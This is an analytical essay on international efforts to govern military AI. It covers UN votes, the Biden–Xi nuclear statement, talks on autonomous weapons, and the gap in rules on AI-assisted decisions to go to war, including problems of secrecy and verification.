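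Nuclear-armed states have gone further on launch decisions than on anything else. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep human control of nuclear decisions. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two countries' first joint statement of this kind, but it covers only that decision, so a president who launched because an AI system had reported incoming missiles would still have complied with it. The two leaders set up no way to check compliance, and it is hard to see what they could have inspected.

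### How states voted at the United Nations

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239, which asked the secretary-general to collect views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons. His report followed in June 2025. The resolution did not require states to change anything, but it gave them a place to discuss AI decision support, which the talks on autonomous weapons did not provide.

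The Assembly returned to the subject in December 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records the votes.

| Resolution, December 2025 | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, control and communications | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United Kingdom, United States |
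| Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The Netherlands and South Korea proposed the first text, which set up informal talks in Geneva. The United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the US delegation as saying that the new one risked an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The objection is hard to explain for a three-day meeting unless Washington expected it to lead to rules, as the meeting's supporters plainly hoped.

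Mexico proposed the nuclear resolution, in which the Assembly demanded human control and oversight of the systems that command nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it; China, India and Pakistan did not. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, called the resolution an important step and the nuclear-armed states' resistance a sign of grave danger.

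Britain, France and the United States opposed Mexico's text although they had pledged human control three years earlier. They may have objected to its scope rather than its principle. Their pledge concerns nuclear decisions, while Mexico's text covers the whole command system and describes human control as a measure "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". A state that plans to use AI in warning or communications could keep a pledge about decisions and still object to a demand covering the whole system. The votes are therefore weak evidence that these governments want machines to launch missiles, but they suggest that the governments want no outside rules on what happens before a launch.

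### What happened in 2026

The Geneva talks took place on 15–17 June. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes them as the first such gathering under UN auspices, held to consider the risks and opportunities of applying AI to military targeting. The meeting had a mandate to look beyond autonomous weapons, but the discussion apparently still focused on battlefield uses of AI.

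At the Security Council in September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while the Chinese representative called for limits and close cooperation, according to the Russian site CNews. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, suggested that some powers wanted to protect their technological lead. China has been more cautious in practice than in his speech, since it has abstained in voting on autonomous weapons.

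On 25 September, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for it and China to alert each other to AI incidents. According to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026), the channel would cover AI safety issues that could threaten national security. That report, published almost four weeks later, still called the channel a proposal, which suggests it was not yet working.

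The near-boarding of the Chinese ship, which CNN had reported a week before the announcement, illustrates a weakness of such a channel. By CNN's account, the Americans preparing the operation did not know they had an AI incident until shortly before it was due to start, so until then they would have had nothing to report. They could still have asked Beijing what the ship was carrying. Washington asked a similar question in 1993 and eventually got an inspection. Officials could therefore catch mistakes that nobody had yet recognised if they also used the channel to ask questions.

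The UN disarmament institute, UNIDIR, planned to open a forum on military AI on 22 October for governments, companies and researchers. Its director, Robin Geiss, said that AI was entering areas including early warning and information gathering, and that it was hard to tell at what point people lose control. His remarks come close to describing the problem of AI in decisions to use force. But ETV Bharat reported that Geiss was vague about what the forum would do, and the institute's planned guidelines for industry are voluntary. All five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have helped fund the centre that runs the forum, including the four that voted against Mexico's resolution.

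At the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on human control. PressAfrik reports that the United States considered the UN the wrong place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain". On 30 October the committee nevertheless approved the third Dutch–Korean resolution on military AI with 171 votes in favour, eight more than at the same stage in 2025. According to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), the new text provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. Although this would only be talk, it could become a regular place to raise AI's role in starting wars. The full Assembly usually votes on the committee's texts in December.

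The talks on autonomous weapons, held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, have advanced further and met stronger resistance. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on rules and five opposed it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). Thanh Niên's *LHQ tranh luận về 'rô bốt sát thủ'* ("UN debates 'killer robots'") reported that the United States proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding arrangement, while campaigners and the Red Cross wanted a one-year timetable.

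On 21 November, after negotiating all night, the members agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections had forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement", and Beatrice Fihn, who founded the advocacy group Lex International, calling it "pushing the can down the road for two more years".

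Three days later, another UN committee approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. According to CNews, the text explicitly excludes military use. 72news reports that Russia's UN ambassador has said he sees no reason for further limits on military AI.

### Do the rules neglect the decision to start a war?

Erskine and Miller argue that international regulation has a "blind spot" because negotiators have rarely discussed limits on AI in decisions to use force. They argue that the dangers people see in battlefield AI, such as deference to a machine, would be even more harmful in these decisions. The main texts support much of this claim.

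| Text | Autonomous weapons | Nuclear launch | Software that advises on using force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons talks, due to report by 2028 | Yes | No | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | No | By implication, as a high-consequence use |
| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | Yes | Yes, including actions that inform the decision | Partly, through its list of risks and its reference to the Charter |
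| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | No | Yes, but only the decision | No |
| Resolution 79/239 and its successors | Not the focus | Not specifically | Open for discussion |
| Nuclear command resolution, 2025 | No | Yes, the whole command system | Only within nuclear command |

Decision support in conventional war is the most neglected area. A treaty on autonomous weapons could restrain some automated self-defence, such as an armed underwater vehicle, but not a program that warns a prime minister of an imminent invasion by a neighbour. None of these texts requires a state to label AI-written intelligence, seek a second source or keep a record before it attacks with conventional weapons.

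AI's role in decisions to use force now gets more attention, as Erskine and Miller acknowledge. The Seoul summit and Resolution 79/239 both addressed military uses of AI beyond weapons, and the 2026 talks gave states more chances to do so. By December 2026 the subject was no longer entirely absent from international discussions, but states had agreed on nothing specific about it.

Diplomats have argued mainly about weapons and the law on how states fight, partly because the UN's discussion of AI began with weapons. Interviewed by Goldberg in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation traces that discussion to 2013, when a human rights expert raised the danger that autonomous weapons might target civilians. The law on how states fight also includes a 1977 treaty that diplomats can build on. It obliges its members to review the legality of every new weapon,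 but there is no similar duty to review a program that helps a government decide whether to fight. Erskine and Miller add that such a program looks harmless because it also has civilian uses and its output is only advice, even though that advice could lead to thousands of strikes.

The UN Charter already prohibits aggression whether or not a machine recommended it, so a sceptic could argue that there is no gap. But the Charter contains almost no rules on how a government should decide to use force. A careless process can lead a government that means to obey the law into an unlawful war, and a legal judgement afterwards comes too late for the people attacked. Still, the case for a new rule would be stronger if anyone could point to a war that AI had helped to start.

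### Secrecy, verification and sovereignty

The objection that states need secrecy is partly right. A state that revealed how its warning software works would help an enemy deceive it, for example by showing which movements fail to trigger an alarm. Even a general rule gives an attacker useful information. If a state may not strike without confirmation from two kinds of sensor, the attacker knows that jamming one could delay the response. The state can reduce this risk by applying the rule only to first strikes and by treating the loss of a sensor as a reason to disperse its forces. It can also promise to use a second source without saying what the source is. Governments have disclosed more sensitive information than this, including the locations of their missile silos.

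Verification is the most serious difficulty, because inspectors can count missiles but not uses of software. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspections a year, although these stopped in 2020. If, hypothetically, 10 of a state's 100 launchers broke the rules, inspectors who checked 18 at random would have about an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. But a state could show inspectors software that waits for human approval and replace it after they left. In a crisis, the leader could also ignore the rule without changing the software.

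After an incident, a state could use its decision log to support its account of what happened. It could compute a short code from the log, known as a cryptographic hash, and immediately give the code to its rival or to the UN. Any later change to the log would produce a different code, so if the state released the log a year later, anyone could check that it had not been rewritten. Sharing the code would reveal no secrets, but it would not prove that the log was honest or complete when officials wrote it. This method would be most useful to a government that had made a genuine mistake and wanted to be believed.

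Because promises about software are hard to verify, states have reason to rely more on visible safety measures, such as keeping forces apart. A promise that cannot be checked should not persuade a rival to relax its defences, but it can still change behaviour within the state that makes it. Officers who train under a rule against acting on AI alone will probably ask for a second source in a crisis, and a legal adviser can cite the rule.

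Erskine and Miller expect states to resist limits on their internal decisions and on their sovereign right to make war. The claim to a right to make war is weak in law, since UN members have already given up the right to start wars as they please and must report any use of force in self-defence. The objection to limits on internal decisions is stronger, because a cabinet that had to prove to foreigners how it weighed its intelligence would give up more than it does by accepting a ban on a type of mine. Few governments would agree to provide such proof.

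Much of the resistance seems to be to the UN rather than to agreements in general. The United States voted against three days of talks in Geneva, but within a year it had announced a channel with China for communicating about incidents. Such a channel benefits two rivals that fear each other's mistakes, and neither has to accept the judgement of the other 191 UN members. These bilateral agreements are probably the easiest to reach, but each protects only the states that sign it. India and Pakistan, whose missiles could reach each other in minutes, would have to negotiate their own.
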